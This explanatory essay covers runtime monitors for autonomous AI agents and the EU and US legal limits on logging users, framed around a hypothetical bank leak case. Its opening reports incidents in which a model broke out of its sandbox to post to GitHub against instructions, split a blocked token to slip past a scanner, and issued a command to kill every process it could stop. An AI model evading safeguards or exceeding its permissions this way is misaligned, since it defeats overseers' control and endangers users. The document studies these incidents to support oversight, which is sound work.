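A review after 30 minutes is too late to stop a harmful action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer monitor that can intervene during a session. OpenAI built it after a model designed to work alone for long periods got round its restrictions. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post results on GitHub, despite instructions to post them only to Slack. In another, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran.

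OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over longer tasks, gave users a better view of each session, and added the monitor. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore delays the session, and the delay may be long if the session is unattended.

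OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. OpenAI does not report error rates or the number of tasks, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out before running. Someone who rated actions by the damage they could have done might have judged it more serious.

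OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. It had made the first version deliberately cautious. It was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't say how often they occurred. The running cost is also unclear. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems, but gives no figure.

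Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block by auto mode's classifier. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms. If each session had about 26 checked actions and errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% would be enough to cause a false alarm in 10% of sessions. Gusto also sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy with its own checks, as Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* explains, so the classifier accounts for only part of what Gusto's controls block.

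Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Using a language model to grade the harm, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they did. Since Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, these percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

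All these figures from live use come from companies assessing their own products or safeguards. Outside firms ran some of Anthropic's controlled tests, but Anthropic commissioned or arranged them. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes the model's own alignment as the main protection against this kind of harm in a large public release. The company values monitoring mainly for making misbehaviour more visible.

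## What may and must an organisation record about its users?

To review a false alarm or trace a leak, the bank needs a record of what happened. A monitor that checks the Orion email properly has to collect a lot of information about the analyst, and the bank must decide how much of it to keep.

| What the monitor can store | In the Orion session | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Summarise the Orion file and send it to Dana" | Anything she tells the assistant, such as a health problem or a complaint about her manager |
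| Responses | The summary, with the bid price | Other clients' secrets |
| Documents read | The files in the Orion folder | What she is working on |
| Identity | Her account, role, device and login time | Her hours and location |
| Tool calls | The email to Dana | Whom she writes to, and how often |
| Risk scores | 0.64 after the bid price | How suspicious the bank finds her |
| Inferred intent | "May be passing on deal terms" | An accusation that may be false |

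An ordinary access log would show only that a user opened a folder at 10:02. The monitor's record also includes her prompts, which show what she wanted from the folder, and a classifier's risk scores and guesses about her intent. People often use an assistant to think aloud, so their prompts can include doubts and half-finished drafts that they would never send to a colleague. The scores and guesses are uncertain, but someone who reads them in a log a year later may mistake them for facts.

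The stored summary also reveals the bid price to anyone who can read it, so the bank has to guard the log as carefully as the Orion folder.

Almost all of this material concerns innocent people. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions a day, six months produces about 18 million sessions, of which about 1,800 are hostile.

### When EU law requires a log

Suppose the analyst works in the bank's Frankfurt office. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk. An assistant that summarises documents usually isn't high-risk, but the monitor may be, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk.

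Whether a monitoring system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its purpose. In the European Commission's worked examples, a law firm's system is high-risk because it scores associates on their behaviour and uses the scores to allocate work. A courier company's system is not high-risk because it tracks parcels and tells only the employee in charge when one goes missing, so any monitoring of workers is incidental. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, interprets the draft guidelines as allowing routine tools with little impact to fall outside the high-risk category, but not tools whose output materially affects workers' rights or prospects. It adds that a system that profiles people can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks.

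A leak monitor could fall on either side. A rule that looks up Dana's address in the team list evaluates an address, and fixed rules written entirely by people are probably not AI under the Act. But a risk score attached to the analyst evaluates a person, and the bank would find it hard to call that incidental if her manager could see the score.

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't expressly require an employment monitor to store whole prompts.

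The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. The bank would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the authorities if it may present a risk as the Act defines one;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise;
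- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work;
- inform people when the system makes decisions about them or assists in making them.

Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires. They can also meet the general duty to monitor the system by following that law's internal governance rules.

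A retention policy may not be enough. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many mid-sized companies can't prove that their policy covers a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. The bank should therefore try retrieving the Orion record before the record is needed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confused delegation or weak human oversight. This is an argument about what the law should mean, not a ruling. Recording much of the missing information would not harm privacy. For example, the bank can record who approved the Orion email and which facts the approver saw without keeping the rest of the analyst's conversation.

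These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still gave both dates in November 2026, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the Act's core requirements have not changed.

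A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bank could therefore avoid these duties for a time by installing a monitor in November 2027, but relying on this would be unwise because monitors need frequent updates, and one of them might count as a significant change. The bank also has little technical guidance on what to log. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers quality management.

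### Limits on the record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the bank's monitor, and the AI Act leaves it in force. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires the bank to collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. If the bank stores the analyst's prompts to detect leaks, her manager can't simply search them to see how hard she works. Data minimisation limits the bank to the data it needs for that purpose, and storage limitation requires it to delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them.

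The bank also needs a legal basis for the monitoring. An employee's consent is a weak one, because she can rarely refuse her employer freely. The bank would more probably rely on its legitimate interest in protecting client secrets, which it has to weigh against her interests. It should expect to write a data protection impact assessment before it starts monitoring on this scale. The assessment covers the processing, why it is necessary, the risks to staff and the measures against those risks. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the system supplier's information for this assessment where the GDPR requires one.

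The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Blocking one email probably doesn't qualify, but dismissing someone would. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By that reasoning, the bank can't avoid the rule by having a manager approve decisions based on the risk score without scrutiny.

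The AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025. The European Commission notes that no safeguard makes such a system lawful. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* describes the ban as covering emotion recognition based on biometric data, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On that reading, the bank may not infer the analyst's stress from her voice or typing rhythm. A monitor that labels her "resentful" from the words of her prompts probably falls outside the ban, but the bank would still have to justify the label under the GDPR.

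The ban has exceptions that aren't in its text. *AI at Work* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, criticises the Commission's guidelines for exempting systems used in personal training from the ban, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect the person's job. A bank that relied on this exception would have to keep the results out of its ordinary monitoring logs.

Workers' representatives may have more power than the AI Act gives them. Article 26 entitles them only to information, but the Act lets countries keep rules that favour workers. In Germany, a works council, elected by staff to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. If the Frankfurt office has one, the bank has to negotiate the use of the monitor with it, including who may read the logs and for how long.

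In *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European regulators, considered a case much like the Orion email, in which software scans outgoing email for confidential data. It recommended explaining the software's rules to staff and warning the sender before a suspicious email leaves, so that she can cancel it. More generally, it preferred preventing misuse to detecting it. The opinion predates language-model assistants, but its advice suits a control plane, which can hold the email briefly instead of building a history of the sender. However, the warning also shows a dishonest employee what to avoid.

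The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and federal wiretapping law lets employers monitor communications with consent or, in some circumstances, for business purposes. New York State requires private employers who monitor email or internet use to give new staff written notice and get their acknowledgement. That law doesn't require an impact assessment or limit how much the employer keeps. California's privacy law is closer to the GDPR because it gives employees of larger companies rights to see and delete some of their data.

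American financial rules may even require the bank to keep more. Securities brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years. The rule would cover an Orion email from the bank's New York brokerage, though it is less clear whether a prompt to an assistant counts as a communication. A bank with offices in both cities should therefore set retention periods by office and type of record, instead of applying the longest one everywhere.

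### Six weeks after the email

Suppose the target company's shares jump six weeks after the analyst sent her summary, before anyone has announced the bid. An investigator wants her whole conversation, Dana's replies and every other session that mentioned Orion. But most of those sessions belong to people who had nothing to do with the leak, and some contain private information.

The bank has to keep some of this information if its client is a listed company. EU market-abuse rules then require advisers to list everyone with access to the inside information, why they have it and when they obtained it, and to keep the list for at least five years. Anyone who reads the bid price in the monitor's log may belong on the list too. The list doesn't need to include any conversations.

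The conflict between deleting and keeping records is sharper when the monitor wrongly accuses someone. Suppose it recorded that the analyst "may be passing on deal terms", and a reviewer cleared her the next day. Data minimisation is a reason to delete the guess. But if the monitor is high-risk, the guess may be part of a log that the bank must keep for at least six months, and auditors need it to count false alarms. Article 26 lets data-protection law change the six-month minimum, but the GDPR sets no fixed period to replace it. The bank can reduce the harm by marking the guess as wrong, removing her name from it and hiding it from anyone who reviews her later sessions.

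The bank could divide the Orion record like this:

| Record | Possible retention |
|---|---|
| Text of sessions without a flag | 30 days |
| Text of flagged sessions | Until the review and any challenge are over |
| The monitor's decisions, with the rule, document label, recipient and reviewer | At least six months if the monitor is high-risk, and longer if financial rules require it |
| Entries on the insider list | At least five years |

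The first period is only an example, and the bank would have to justify its own choice. The bank also needs a way to suspend deletion. The EU's AI Office can order operators under its supervision to retain data, and a court or financial regulator may do the same.

### What privacy costs an investigation

Deleting text early removes the most private material. Keeping all text for 30 days instead of six months would reduce the number of stored sessions from about 18 million to 3 million. But the bank would also lose the text of hostile sessions that the monitor missed and that came to light only after 30 days. If the monitor misses one hostile session in ten, and half of those come to light that late, the bank would lose the text of one hostile session in 20. Keeping text for 90 days would preserve some of these, but the bank would store three times as many innocent conversations.

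Deletion also limits what auditors can check. They can still rerun fixed rules, but they cannot rerun a model judge once its input has been deleted. The tamper-evident chain of records should contain a fingerprint of each text instead of the text itself, so that the bank can delete the text without breaking the chain.

Pseudonyms help while the text exists. The policy engine needs the analyst's real identity when it decides, but the stored copy can replace it with a code:

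pseudonym = HMAC(secret key, staff number)

HMAC is the same keyed function that protects macaroons. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because if the bank has 20,000 employees, anyone who obtained the log could hash every staff number in well under a second and look for matches. With HMAC they would also need the key, which the bank can store elsewhere.

Replacing a user's name with a pseudonym makes it harder to judge whether a request was odd. A reviewer can't tell that the person asking about Orion is on the Orion team unless the log also gives her role, and a detailed role may identify her. The wording of her prompts can identify her as well. Because pseudonymous records can still be traced to a person in these ways, the GDPR treats them as personal data. If the pseudonym stays the same, a reviewer can follow one person across sessions. Changing it every month gives more privacy but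 makes the parts of a slow leak look unrelated.

Redaction before storage goes further, because the private detail never enters the log. The bank can replace telephone numbers, health details and the bid price with tags. But redaction software makes mistakes, and no investigator can recover what it wrongly removed. If it has replaced the price, the investigator can't use the log to prove that the price was in the email. A keyed fingerprint of the original summary would help only if the investigator found an exact copy elsewhere, because changing a comma changes the fingerprint.

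Separate access lets the bank keep information that few people can read. A reviewer might see the flag, the pseudonym and the part of the conversation that triggered the flag. An investigator would need a case number and a second person's approval to learn the analyst's name or read the rest, and the system would record each search. This might delay an investigation by a few hours, but it shouldn't delay the response to a leak in progress, because an enforcement point can hold an email before any reviewer knows who wrote it. As with LiteLLM's releases, the second approval protects staff only if two people examine the request.

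### Contesting a flag

A person can challenge a flag only if she knows about it. When the engine blocks the Orion email, it can show the analyst which rule applied and offer her a way to object. Someone other than the original reviewer should then read her explanation and be able to release the email and correct her record. The GDPR gives people the right to see their personal data and have inaccuracies corrected. It also requires safeguards for the automated decisions it permits on the basis of a contract, consent or a specific law, and these normally include the right to have a person reconsider the decision.

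If the monitor raises 100 false alarms a day and 30 people object, reviewing their objections at ten minutes each takes five hours. Some of that time is recovered later, because a successful objection identifies a rule that needs changing. Objections also reveal mistakes that the bank's own reviewers missed.

The greater drawback is that notice can warn a guilty person, who may delete messages or alert an accomplice. The bank may have grounds to delay telling the analyst about a flag while it investigates a specific suspicion, but not to keep every flag secret permanently. During any delay, it should preserve the text of the conversation. If it deleted the conversation on day 30 and told her about the flag on day 45, she would have lost the evidence that could clear her.
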